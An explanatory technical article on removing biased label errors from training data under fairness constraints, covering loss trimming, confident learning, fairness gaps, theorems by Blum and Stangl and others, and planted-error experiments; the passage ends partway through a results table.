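# Filtering training data under fairness constraints: removing unfair label errors and what it does to accuracy

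## Unfair label errors and the filters meant to remove them

A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples that people have already labeled. Each example pairs a description (a résumé, a chest X-ray) with a label (qualified or not, diseased or not). If the people who assign the labels misjudge one demographic group more often than another, the classifier learns their misjudgments. One remedy is to delete the mislabeled examples from the training data with a rule called a filter, a process also called sample selection or pruning. Filters select examples for deletion by how badly they fit the pattern of the rest, so they can also delete correct examples from a small group, which often fit badly too. A group-blind filter applies the same rule to everyone, regardless of group. A fairness-constrained filter limits or adjusts its deletions so that they, or the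 finished model's errors, do not fall mainly on one group.

Suppose a company keeps records on 1,000 past applicants, 700 from group A and 300 from group B, and half of each group was qualified. The hiring manager judged group A correctly but marked 30 of the 150 qualified applicants from group B as unqualified. The records therefore show 50% of group A and 40% of group B as qualified, and a model trained on them will tend to rate B applicants too low. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, motivate their theory with a very similar example, in which a résumé-scoring system learns from a biased manager's past scores.

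The label an example should have is its clean label, as opposed to the recorded one. Write $y$ for the clean label, $\tilde y$ for the recorded label and $g$ for the group. Two error rates then describe the labelling of each group:

- the share of true positives recorded as negative, $P(\tilde y = 0 \mid y = 1, g)$
- the share of true negatives recorded as positive, $P(\tilde y = 1 \mid y = 0, g)$

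Label bias means that at least one of these rates differs between groups. Careless labelling that gets 10% of every group's labels wrong is noise but not label bias. In the hiring records, both rates are zero for group A, while group B's rates are 20% and zero. Blum and Stangl study this one-sided pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, also allow a second error, in which unqualified members of the privileged group get the favourable label. This second error considerably affects what happens to the majority.

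*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) lists both limited resources and annotator bias as causes of unfair label errors. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, collect examples of both: less accurate cancer diagnoses for women and for people on lower incomes, crowdsourced crime labels biased against certain racial groups, and unequal assessments of boys' and girls' mathematical ability. Errors can also occur in labels that aren't yes-or-no. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study annotations that mark out regions of an image and can vary in quality or style between groups.

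In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative in seven datasets. They then measured how much less often the resulting model recognised true positives in that group than in the advantaged group. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting high income, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. On Folktables, an employment dataset, it stayed at 0.05. They attribute the difference to Adult's stronger proxies, which are features from which a model can work out a person's group. Because the proxies in Folktables are weak, the error isn't confined to the disadvantaged group, and as more labels are flipped, the model also recognises fewer of the advantaged group's true positives.

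In the same experiments, leaving women out of the Adult training data altogether pushed the gap to 0.21, the same as mislabelling a fifth of the positives did. On most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group changed little. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of the positives mislabelled, removing the group gave a smaller average gap than keeping it, though only one of those differences clearly exceeded the spread between runs. Deleting a group's data can therefore widen the gap a lot or not at all, depending on the dataset and on how inaccurate the deleted labels were.

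### Loss trimming and confident learning

Most filters build on one of two rules. Loss trimming relies on the loss, a number that grows as a model's prediction moves away from the recorded label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. The user picks a share τ of the data to keep, and the filter looks for the model parameters θ and the kept set S that together give the smallest total loss:

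$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \tau n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell_\theta(x_i,\tilde y_i)$$

Solving this exactly is intractable in general. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) instead alternate between training a model and selecting data. They train on everything, keep the share τ of examples with the lowest loss, retrain on those, recompute all the losses, and repeat for a few rounds. This works because neural networks tend to fit clean examples earlier in training than corrupted ones. With 40% of the labels systematically wrong on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, compared with 90% for a model trained only on the clean examples. Those tests did not consider demographic groups, and trimming looked less safe when later researchers included them.

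Confident learning does not fix the number of deletions in advance. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) assembled the method from earlier ideas.

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no example gets its prediction from a model that has already seen its label.
2. For each class $j$, take all the examples recorded as $j$ and average the probability that the model gives to $j$. This average is the threshold $t_j$.
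3. Flag an example recorded as $i$ if the model gives some other class $j$ a probability of at least $t_j$. If several classes pass their thresholds, the most probable one counts.
4. Delete the flagged examples and retrain.

The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about one class than another. If applicants recorded as qualified have an average predicted probability of 0.75 for "qualified", an applicant recorded as unqualified is flagged only if their probability for "qualified" is at least 0.75. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the rule finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which label bias violates by definition.

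Both rules can go wrong on the hiring records, in different ways. In the easiest case, résumés reveal perfectly who is qualified, and the model also sees the group. It then predicts the record "qualified" with probability 1 for qualified A applicants and 0.8 for qualified B applicants, because the manager recorded a fifth of the latter as unqualified. Those 30 wrong labels have the highest loss (−ln 0.2, about 1.6), so trimming removes them first. With τ at 0.97 it stops there. With τ at 0.9 it must remove another 70 examples, and these all come from the 120 B applicants whom the manager correctly recorded as qualified (loss 0.22), since every other example, including all of group A, has a loss of zero. The kept data now hold 50 qualified and 150 unqualified applicants from group B, a rate of 25%, which is further from the truth than the 40% in the unfiltered records. A model retrained on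 these data would still judge B applicants correctly, because no contradictory labels remain. If résumés only hinted at qualification, the missing positives would lower its predictions for group B.

Confident learning flags none of the 30 wronged applicants. Its threshold for "qualified" is the average score of all 470 applicants with that label, (350 × 1 + 120 × 0.8) / 470, or about 0.95, and the wronged applicants score only 0.8. Group A's clean labels raise the threshold above any B applicant's score. A separate threshold for group B would be 0.8 and would catch all 30. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would also catch them, because it would give every qualified applicant 0.94 and the threshold would be 0.94 too. If the manager had marked down more than half of the qualified B applicants, the wrong label would fit the records better than the right one, and trimming would start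 by deleting the correct examples.

So far the model has had enough data on both groups. Real datasets often hold few examples from the smaller one, and a model that has seen few cases of a pattern gives it low probability even where every label is right. Suppose the model gives a qualified, correctly labeled B applicant with an unusual career a 0.25 chance of being qualified. Her loss is 1.39, against 0.16 for a typical applicant at 0.85, so trimming would delete her among the first. The model gives "unqualified" the other 0.75, so confident learning also flags her if the average confidence for that class is 0.70. Zhang and colleagues designed their adjusted thresholds to address this problem. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), by the same lead author, returns to it and notes that an example can be hard to fit because of a wrong annotation,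 real ambiguity or an atypical pattern. A single loss value does not separate the three. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) found that in COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, the smallest combination of group and label also had the highest loss throughout training, so trimming would discard it most.

Shen and Sanghavi analyse the extreme case, in which the data come from several populations, each with its own relation between features and outcome. If τ is smaller than one population's share and the starting model is close enough to that population's pattern, trimming moves the model towards that pattern and discards the others as bad data. They count this as a success, and it was one for their purposes. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on a mixture of 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing. The clothing pictures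 were not defective, only outnumbered and unwanted by the researchers, but after five rounds of training with trimming the generator produced only digits.

### Three fairness gaps

Researchers judge whether a filter helped by comparing how the finished model treats the groups. The example below shows an imaginary model's decisions on 1,000 new applicants whose clean labels are known.

| | Group A (700) | Group B (300) |
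|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 315 of 350 (90%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 70 of 350 (20%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All applicants accepted | 385 of 700 (55%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model gives the favourable outcome, regardless of who deserves it. Here it is 55 minus 40, or 15 points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among only the people who are truly positive, here the qualified, and it is 20 points. The equalized odds gap covers both the truly positive (20 points) and the truly negative (10 points), and papers usually report the larger figure or an average. Roh and colleagues compare each group with the overall rate instead of with the other group, which would turn the 15-point parity gap into 10.5, so their figures are not directly comparable with those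 in other papers.

Unlike demographic parity, the other two gaps are calculated from labels, so biased labels can distort them. Suppose the manager also labelled these new applicants, again marking 30 qualified B applicants as unqualified, and the model accepted 21 of the 30. Group B would then appear to have 180 unqualified applicants. The model accepted 36 of them, or 20%, the same rate as for group A. The 10-point gap among unqualified applicants would seem to disappear, though the model's decisions had not changed. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that rejects everybody has a gap of zero on all three measures. Evaluating a model therefore also requires measuring its accuracy, which depends on whose labels count as right.

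### What harm to the majority can mean

In this literature, "majority" means the larger group, which the wrong labels often, but not always, favour. Fairness papers commonly warn that protecting a minority harms the majority, and the harm can be any of three different losses. In a variant of the hiring example, the manager also approved 35 of group A's 350 unqualified applicants. One model reproduces these records, and another classifies every applicant correctly.

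| Group A (700 applicants) | Model that copies the records | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against clean labels | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy against biased labels | 100% | 95% |
| Share accepted | 55% | 50% |

Moving from the first model to the second costs group A five points of accuracy on the recorded labels and five points of favourable decisions that its members never deserved. Measured against clean labels, the group gains five points. Only a fall in that first row means that the model has become worse at judging the majority. (Where jobs are scarce, qualified A applicants may also lose places to qualified B applicants. That is a loss of another kind, and it shows up as a lower acceptance rate among the qualified.)

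The confusion goes back to the start of the field. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, introduced preferential sampling, which ranks training examples by their predicted chance of a favourable label. It then deletes borderline cases among the favoured group's positives and the deprived group's negatives, and duplicates borderline cases among the favoured group's negatives and the deprived group's positives, until both groups have the same rate of positives. With a decision tree on census data, the demographic parity gap fell from 16.48 to 3.32 points and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. They measured accuracy against the original, possibly biased labels, and conceded that insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process.

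Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that the same classifier can show a trade-off on the given data and none on ideal data. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if past unfairness shaped the labels, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a trade-off between fairness and unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) recounts an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues in which fairness and accuracy rose together on fair test data. *ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal of the usual trade-off on a school-performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased set of labels. These results concern overall accuracy and don't show how accuracy changed for the majority group alone.

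A group whose own labels are all correct can still lose accuracy, measured against clean labels. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 people in group A, all correctly labelled, and 400 in group B, where 70% of the true negatives are recorded as positive. When they require equal true positive rates on the recorded labels, accuracy on group A drops from 100% to 50%. They attribute the drop to the constraint, but their counts suggest that the cause is sharing a model with a badly mislabelled group. An unconstrained model trained on the pooled records would learn to accept everybody, which also gives 50% accuracy on group A. Accepting everybody satisfies the constraint too, and makes 110 errors against the recorded labels, compared with 250 for their classifier. A filter that removed group B's label errors would restore group A's accuracy.

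A single accuracy figure for the whole test set cannot reveal any of this. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so with a 70% majority

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = 0.7\,\Delta_{\text{majority}} + 0.3\,\Delta_{\text{minority}}$$

where each Δ is a change in percentage points. An overall gain of one point can combine a one-point loss for the majority with a gain of 5.7 points for the minority, because 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 5.7 is about 1. It can equally combine a two-point gain for the majority with a loss of 1.3 points for the minority, which is what one would fear from a group-blind filter. Both Kamiran and Calders and Roh and colleagues report one accuracy figure for everybody. Adding a fairness gap does not fill the hole, since a gap can close because one group rose or because the other fell.

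### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on filters comes in four kinds, two of which are theorems and experiments with planted errors. Theorems show what must happen if label errors follow an assumed pattern, such as Blum and Stangl's one-sided flips, so their relevance depends on how realistic that pattern is. In experiments with planted errors, researchers flip labels on purpose, so they know which deletions were right and can score each group separately. They treat the original labels as clean, though usually nobody has checked them. Ceccon and colleagues say they call their test data unbiased only in the sense that they injected no bias into it.

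Tests against better labels avoid that assumption by scoring a model on a second, more trustworthy set of labels for the same cases, but few datasets have one. In an audit, researchers run a filter on real data and count the examples it flags in each group. Parikh and colleagues use confident learning this way to estimate how common suspected errors are in each group and in which direction they run, without any clean labels. If an audit shows that a filter would delete twice as many examples from one group as from another, we still don't know whether that group had twice as many errors.

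## Theory: when biased labels can be overcome and when they cannot

A manager who marks down qualified applicants from one group does not always harm the model trained on those records. Blum and Stangl developed a theoretical setting in which the level of bias that starts to cause harm can be calculated exactly, and several later theorems extend or qualify theirs.

In their model, group B makes up a share r of the population and group A the rest. Each group has a best classifier, which makes the fewest errors against clean labels possible from the available features. It accepts a share p of each group. Because features don't fully determine who is qualified, the classifier is wrong with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. These assumptions imply that the groups are equally qualified overall. Bias then gives each truly positive member of B a negative label with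 probability ν, while all other labels stay correct. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data and a model that can apply a different rule to each group. The hiring records fit this model with r = 0.3, p = 0.5 and ν = 0.2, and η is zero if résumés reveal perfectly who is qualified.

### What deletion can repair

Take 1,000 members of group B whom the best classifier would accept, and let η be 0.1, so that 900 of them are truly positive. At ν = 0.2, 180 of the 900 get negative labels, which leaves 720 positive labels against 280 negative ones. Plain training, which minimises errors against the recorded labels, still accepts these people. It stops doing so once the negative labels outnumber the positive ones, so it needs

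$$(1-\eta)(1-\nu) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When η is 0.1, this fails once ν passes 0.44. With unlimited data, plain training finds the best classifier when ν is just below that limit and rejects everyone in group B when ν is just above it.

Blum and Stangl do not analyse filters, but what a filter would do follows from their model. Suppose that a perfect filter deletes every wrong label and nothing else. At ν = 0.6 the 1,000 people carry 360 positive labels, 540 wrong negative ones and 100 correct negative ones. Plain training on these records rejects them all. Without the 540 wrong labels the count is 360 against 100, and plain training accepts them again. The condition after perfect deletion is

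$$(1-\eta)(1-\nu) > \eta$$

which holds until ν reaches 0.89, twice the earlier limit.

The 540 people are still missing from the data, however. Blum and Stangl separately study under-representation, in which each true positive from group B stays in the training data with probability β. Perfect deletion turns mislabelling into exactly this kind of under-representation, with β = 1 − ν. If p is one half, half of group B is truly positive, but only 29% of its records are positive in the filtered data, compared with 20% before filtering. A yes-or-no decision can still be correct, but the predicted probabilities are wrong, because the model now gives the people it accepts a 78% chance of being qualified when the true figure is 90%.

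The filter doesn't have to find every wrong label. If it never flags a correct one, it must find 22% of the wrong labels at ν = 0.5, 52% at ν = 0.6 and 89% at ν = 0.8 for plain training to recover the best classifier. But it can't identify them from the records alone, because the 540 wrongly labelled people and the 100 correctly labelled ones have the same kinds of features and the same recorded label.

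Above the limit of 0.44, where negative labels are in the majority, loss trimming would miss the wrong labels and start by deleting the correct positive ones. Below the limit, plain training works without trimming. So in this model, with unlimited data, trimming never fixes a classifier that would otherwise have failed.

Confident learning with separate thresholds for each group does much better. If p is again one half, B has another 1,000 members whom the best classifier would reject. At ν = 0.6, a model trained on the records gives the first 1,000 a 0.36 chance of a positive label and the second 1,000 a 0.04 chance. The threshold for "positive" is the average score of the 400 people in B labeled positive, about 0.33. Everyone in the first 1,000 scores above it, so the filter flags all 640 of their negative labels. It also flags the 40 positive labels among the second 1,000. Both sets of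 flagged labels include correct ones, but all the remaining labels agree with the best classifier. The same calculation gives this result for any ν below 1. With a single threshold for both groups, group A's scores raise it to about 0.75, the filter leaves all 640 negative labels in place, and the retrained model rejects group B as before.

This result depends heavily on the model's simplicity. Each group contains only two kinds of people, and the average of two scores always falls between them. Real scores vary continuously, so their average can fall in the wrong place.

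### Equal opportunity without deletion

Blum and Stangl's own remedy leaves the data alone and constrains the model. It looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased records among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the same records, meaning that they accept the same share of recorded positives in both groups. Their theorem covers relabelling and under-representation together. Let $\beta_P$ and $\beta_N$ be the probabilities that a true positive and a true negative from group B stay in the data. The procedure finds the best classifier if

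$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta_P(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_N\big) > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta_N - (1-2\nu)\beta_P\,\eta\big) > 0$$

With relabelling alone, both β's equal 1. The second inequality then always holds, and the first simplifies to

$$\nu < \frac{1-2\eta}{2r(1-\eta)}$$

This works for two reasons. First, the bias removes positive labels from B's true positives at random, so those who keep their labels are a fair sample of the group's true positives. The best classifier accepts the same share of them as of group A's positives, so it passes the test even on biased records. Second, a model that accepts none of B's recorded positives must also accept none of A's, which adds errors. For example, with 700 applicants from A, 300 from B, η = 0.1 and ν = 0.6, the best classifier accepts 350 from A and 150 from B. The 150 carry 54 positive labels and 96 negative ones,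 so rejecting them would save 42 errors against the records. But the model would then also have to reject A's 350, who carry 315 positive labels and 35 negative ones, and that would add 280 errors. The best rule for group B is therefore preserved only if group A has enough clean labels.

Blum and Stangl prove that only three classifiers need to be compared: the best classifier, the one that rejects everybody and the one that accepts everybody. They start from any pair of classifiers that satisfies the constraint and remove its offsetting mistakes, which never raises the error on the records. The resulting pair departs from the best classifier in only one direction, by the same amount in both groups. Because the error changes linearly with the size of that departure, it is lowest at one of the three. The two inequalities compare the best classifier with the other two.

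The table compares deletion and the constraint, separately and combined, by the largest ν at which each approach finds the best classifier when group B is 30% of the population. The two columns on perfect deletion are derived from Blum and Stangl's model.

| η | Plain training | Plain training after perfect deletion | Equal opportunity, no deletion | Equal opportunity after perfect deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
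| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.89 | any below 1 | any below 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.95 | any below 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.56 | any below 1 |

A perfect filter doubles the amount of mislabelling that plain training can tolerate, while the fairness constraint divides that amount by r, the wronged group's share of the population. So the constraint alone tolerates more mislabelling than a perfect filter alone if the wronged group is less than half of the population, and less if it is the majority.

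When the theorem applies, the procedure recovers the best classifier for both groups, so the constraint does not reduce group A's accuracy on clean labels. Outside that range, the constraint can hurt group A badly. At η = 0.4 and ν = 0.6, rejecting B's 150 acceptable applicants removes 78 recorded errors, while rejecting A's 350 adds only 70. Constrained training therefore rejects everyone, and accuracy on group A falls from 60% to 50%. Plain training would also reject all of group B, but it would leave accuracy on group A at 60%.

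### Deletion changes which constraint is safe

A constraint can help only if the best classifier satisfies it on the data used for training. Equal opportunity meets this condition before and after perfect deletion, but the other two common constraints do not.

| Does the best classifier satisfy the constraint? | On the unfiltered records | After perfect deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | yes | yes |
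| Equalized odds | no | yes |
| Demographic parity | yes | no |

Equalized odds also compares the groups' false positive rates. In the hiring records, a classifier that judges everyone correctly accepts 30 of the 180 B applicants recorded as unqualified, so it has an apparent false positive rate of 17% for group B and zero for group A. The constraint therefore rules out the perfect classifier until somebody removes the 30 wrong labels.

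For demographic parity the order is reversed. Relabelling does not change anyone's features, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of both groups. Blum and Stangl call this constraint inadequate against relabelling as well as under-representation, which seems too harsh for relabelling. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives an exact condition for demographic parity, which with relabelling alone reduces to the same limit on ν as for equal opportunity. Deletion causes the trouble. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, half of each group is positive and half of B's positives are missing. The best classifier then accepts a third of the remaining B examples and half of group A. Forcing those shares to match would make the model accept unqualified people from group B. The simplest fix is to measure acceptance rates on the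 records before filtering, which is possible because demographic parity doesn't need labels.

Blum and Stangl offer another alternative to deletion, which is to give B's recorded positives extra weight until the weighted share of positives in B matches that in A. For the hiring records the weight is 1.5, which turns 120 positives into 180, equal to the number of recorded negatives. When relabelling is the only bias, this recovers the best classifier for any ν below 1, and it doesn't need a large group A. But it works only if the bias shows up in B's share of positives, and deletion can hide it. For example, suppose group B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified applicants, résumés separate them perfectly, and the manager labels 50 of the qualified ones negative. If 200 of the unqualified applicants are then removed from the data, 50 positive and 150 negative records remain. That is 25% positive,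 exactly the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing, although half of the qualified applicants left in the data still have the wrong label. A filter that mistakenly deletes correct negatives from a small group can have this effect.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real data don't satisfy Blum and Stangl's assumptions exactly. Sharma and Deshpande relax several of them, using the observation that this kind of bias changes each person's apparent chance of being positive but not the ranking within a group. They first prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They then let η differ from person to person, as long as it stays below a common upper bound that is less than one half and the groups remain equally qualified. The same guarantee holds with this bound in place of η.

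For populations without such a ceiling, the analysis uses a classifier that can decline to decide uncertain cases at a fixed penalty. Under the same inequalities, equal opportunity training agrees with the best classifier of this type on every case that the best classifier decides. This result assumes that the best classifier treats the groups equally on those cases. It doesn't cover people whose cases are borderline, where a biased labeller may do the most harm.

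Their most general theorem allows any population and any family of models, such as linear ones, but it requires the most accurate model in the family to be fair and robust. Robust here means that distorting everyone's chances by up to ε would not change which model is most accurate. With relabelling alone, the condition becomes ν ≤ ε/r. If ε is 0.05 and group B is a fifth of the population, the theorem covers mislabelling of up to 25% of B's positives. Blum and Stangl's version, which makes less realistic assumptions, would have covered almost any amount at low η.

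Sharma and Deshpande also study bias that builds up over several rounds. If three successive reviewers each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified B applicants whom the previous one passed, 49% of qualified B applicants end up with the wrong label. At η = 0.1, this exceeds the limit for plain training, even though each reviewer's 20% error rate is well below it.

### When errors run in both directions

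The share of recorded positives that a classifier accepts equals its true positive rate only if the recorded positives are genuine. Sharma and Deshpande give the general relation for a group g, where TPR and FPR are the shares of true positives and true negatives accepted, and the tilde marks the value calculated from recorded labels:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_g = P(y=1\mid\tilde y=1,g)\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + P(y=0\mid\tilde y=1,g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

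The last term is zero under one-sided bias against group B, but not under careless labelling, which also turns some negatives into positives. Wang and colleagues prove that the consequences can be severe when two groups have identical populations but one is labelled correctly and the other has an equal error rate in both directions. A classifier that applies one rule to both groups has the same true positive rate in each. If it must also show equal rates on the recorded labels, the relation above implies that it accepts actual positives and actual negatives equally often, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

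They tested the idea on Adult, the census dataset, by flipping 30% of women's labels in both directions and then requiring equal true positive rates on the records. The measured gap between men and women shrank from 4.7 points to 1.8. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% on men, the larger group, whose labels were untouched, and from 91.6% to 88.3% on women. The model narrowed the gap largely by accepting more people. Among people whose true label was negative, the share it accepted rose from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women.

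Letting the model use a separate rule for each group protects the majority but not the minority. Suppose that résumés reveal qualification perfectly, and a careless manager mislabels 30% of the qualified applicants in minority group B and 30% of the unqualified ones, 45 of each. Training without a fairness constraint still produces a classifier that classifies everyone correctly, but measured against the recorded labels, it accepts 100% of group A's positives and only 70% of B's. To close this apparent gap, the model can reject 105 qualified A applicants, which adds 105 recorded errors, or accept all the unqualified B applicants, which adds 60. Accepting them adds fewer errors, so the constrained model does that, and its true accuracy on group B drops from 100% to 50%. Deleting the 90 wrong labels first would have removed the conflict, so here a filter and a constraint together do much better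 than the constraint alone.

Wang and colleagues also prove a formula for the hidden unfairness of a classifier with equalized odds on the records, in which the true gap between the groups grows in proportion to the difference in their label error rates. The proof assumes that, once the recorded label is known, the true label adds no information about the model's decision. This is generally false, since the decision depends on features that are related to the true label. In the hiring records, for instance, the formula gives a perfect classifier a true positive rate of 83% on group B, when the actual rate is 100%. Their broader conclusion still holds, because if a model has equal error rates on one-sidedly biased records and does better than chance, the relation above (applied to recorded negatives) implies that it accepts unqualified A applicants more often than unqualified B applicants.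 They propose corrected losses, such as group peer loss, that take each group's label error rates into account.

### Accuracy against biased and clean labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used simulation to examine whether fairness reduces accuracy when the labels are biased. They generated data in which the clean labels were independent of group membership, then biased the labels at varying rates. They also used the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, treating its recorded labels as clean, adding bias to them, and subsampling the data so that both groups had the same rate of positives. Apart from one ideal baseline, all the models were trained on biased labels. Three were designed to achieve demographic parity: one used a penalty computed on the training data, one reweighted examples, and one used a penalty computed on a large set of unlabelled data.

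When Wick and colleagues scored the models against the biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes did worse than ordinary training, which is the familiar trade-off. Scored against the clean labels, the same predictions did better than ordinary training, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. Someone who judges a filter by its accuracy on the original labels could therefore reject it because it corrected label errors.

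The result depends on the groups truly having equal rates of positives. In COMPAS without the subsampling, these rates differed, and pursuing parity lowered accuracy when label bias was light, even on the labels treated as clean. It helped only when label bias was heavy.

A second experiment by Wick and colleagues is more relevant to filtering. They held label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data, much as deletion would. The two models that enforced parity using the training data overcompensated, becoming less accurate and unfair to the other group. The model that enforced parity on unlabelled data kept the groups' acceptance rates almost equal throughout. This agrees with the theory that demographic parity should not be measured on the training data once examples are missing from it.

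### The worst case

All these recoveries rely on knowing something about how the errors arose. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies what is possible without that knowledge. In its model, each training example has probability α of being selected, and an adversary may replace the selected examples with anything, including invented features and group membership. The adversary knows the learning algorithm, but the learner sees only the corrupted data.

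Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population and $P_1$ the larger group's. For any learning algorithm there is a population, a set of candidate classifiers and an adversary such that, with probability at least one half, the learner's demographic parity gap exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\}$$

Its error rate is at the same time too high by at least the smaller of α/(1−α) and 2P₀P₁. With 2% of the data corrupted, the excess gap is 5 points if the smaller group is 30% of the population, 11 points if it is 10%, and 52 points if it is 2%. A similar bound holds for equal opportunity, with the smaller group's share of true positives in place of P₀. More data doesn't help, and neither does a filter, because filtering followed by training is also a learning algorithm that uses only the corrupted data.

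The proof uses two populations that differ only in some rare cases, and two classifiers. Each classifier is perfect for one population but less accurate and less fair for the other. In either population, the adversary adds mirror images of the rare cases, with the labels and groups swapped. This makes the resulting datasets indistinguishable, so any learner will pick the wrong classifier at least half of the time in one of the two populations. In a variant of the construction, the learner's classifier is as accurate as possible but still unnecessarily unfair, so checking accuracy would not expose the problem. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that fairly simple learners come within a constant factor of these limits.

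An ordinary prejudiced manager is much weaker than this adversary. The manager changes labels, usually in one direction, but doesn't invent applicants, move them between groups, or design the errors to defeat a particular algorithm. The manager is stronger in one respect, because he or she chooses whose labels to change, while the adversary has to work with examples selected by chance. The bound is also a worst case. It holds for some population and some restricted choice of classifiers, which leaves many situations in which a filter works well. I would not read the 52 points as a forecast for any real dataset, and including them in a report of measured effects would be misleading.

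*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) softens the result by letting the model override its decision for some people with a weighted coin toss. Enforcing demographic parity then reduces accuracy only in proportion to α, which is no worse than learning from corrupted data without a constraint. For equal opportunity the loss is of the order of √α, and for equalized odds an adversary can still force a large loss. But the model satisfies the constraint on the corrupted data, so a gap between groups may remain on clean data. The paper calculates that corrupting 2% of the data can shift the apparent acceptance rate of a group that makes up 10% of the population by up to 17 points.

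The core of the impossibility argument carries over to human bias, even when only labels change. Suppose that 40% of the B applicants with strong résumés are recorded as qualified. Perhaps the records are right and strong résumés mean less in group B, in which case the best classifier rejects these applicants. Or perhaps all of them are qualified and the manager wrongly recorded 60% of them as unqualified, in which case the best classifier accepts them. The records are identical in both cases. Blum and Stangl's theorem resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the groups are equally qualified and equally predictable, and group-specific thresholds in confident learning implicitly make the same assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the filter deletes correct labels and the model gets worse.

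Better evidence can replace the assumption. Konstantinov and Lampert cite earlier findings that even a small trusted dataset can greatly improve learning from corrupted data. Asking several people to label each case is less reliable. If three annotators each independently mislabel 20% of qualified B applicants as unqualified, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 10%. If each mislabels 60%, the vote raises it to 65%, and if they all misjudge the same people, the vote changes nothing. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) derives the rule for combining annotators' labels that makes the fewest errors while keeping the demographic parity gap within a chosen limit. This adds another assumption, because limiting the gap is right only if the groups' true rates are close.

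The remaining assumption is unlimited data. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that any learning method trained on limited data will, for some populations, serve one group worse than another, even if every label is clean and a fair, error-free rule exists. In the worst case, the expected disparity is at least one quarter unless the learner has further information about the problem or an explicit fairness constraint. A perfect filter therefore cannot guarantee equal treatment, and it leaves less data to learn from. At ν = 0.6, with half of group B truly positive, it deletes 30% of group B's examples and none of group A's.

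## Experiments with planted errors: filters that ignore group membership

In the hiring records, trimming deleted exactly the 30 wrong labels as long as the model had plenty of data on both groups and the user chose the right number of deletions. Users can seldom count on either condition. In 2021, Roh and colleagues tested trimming with an ordinary model and real data, using COMPAS with gender as the group. They flipped 10% of the training labels, set the filter to delete 10% of the examples, trained a logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted features) and tested it on unflipped labels. Averaged over five runs, trimming raised accuracy from 0.503 to 0.536. It also raised the equalized odds gap from 0.123 to 0.145, while the demographic parity gap barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.094.

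This is weak evidence that trimming creates disparity. The equalized odds gap after plain training varied by about 0.021 between runs, almost as much as the increase. An accuracy of 0.503 is also no better than a coin toss, and we can learn little from a gap between groups when the model is close to guessing. The accuracy was probably so low because Roh and colleagues flipped the labels that would damage it most, as a saboteur might but a prejudiced or careless annotator would not.

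They attribute the wider gap to the high losses of the smallest combination of group and label. This is an inference, since they do not count how many examples trimming deleted from each group.

Other comparisons in the same paper gave the opposite result. Roh and colleagues also used Adult and a synthetic dataset of 3,200 examples, in which group membership correlates with the label. In a second version of each experiment, they flipped labels in only one group, choosing the group whose flips lowered overall accuracy most. The table shows each gap with plain training and with trimming.

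| Dataset | Where the flips fell | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | either group | 0.123 → 0.145 | 0.093 → 0.094 |
| COMPAS | one group | 0.668 → 0.573 | 0.648 → 0.547 |
| Adult | either group | 0.070 → 0.087 | 0.073 → 0.092 |
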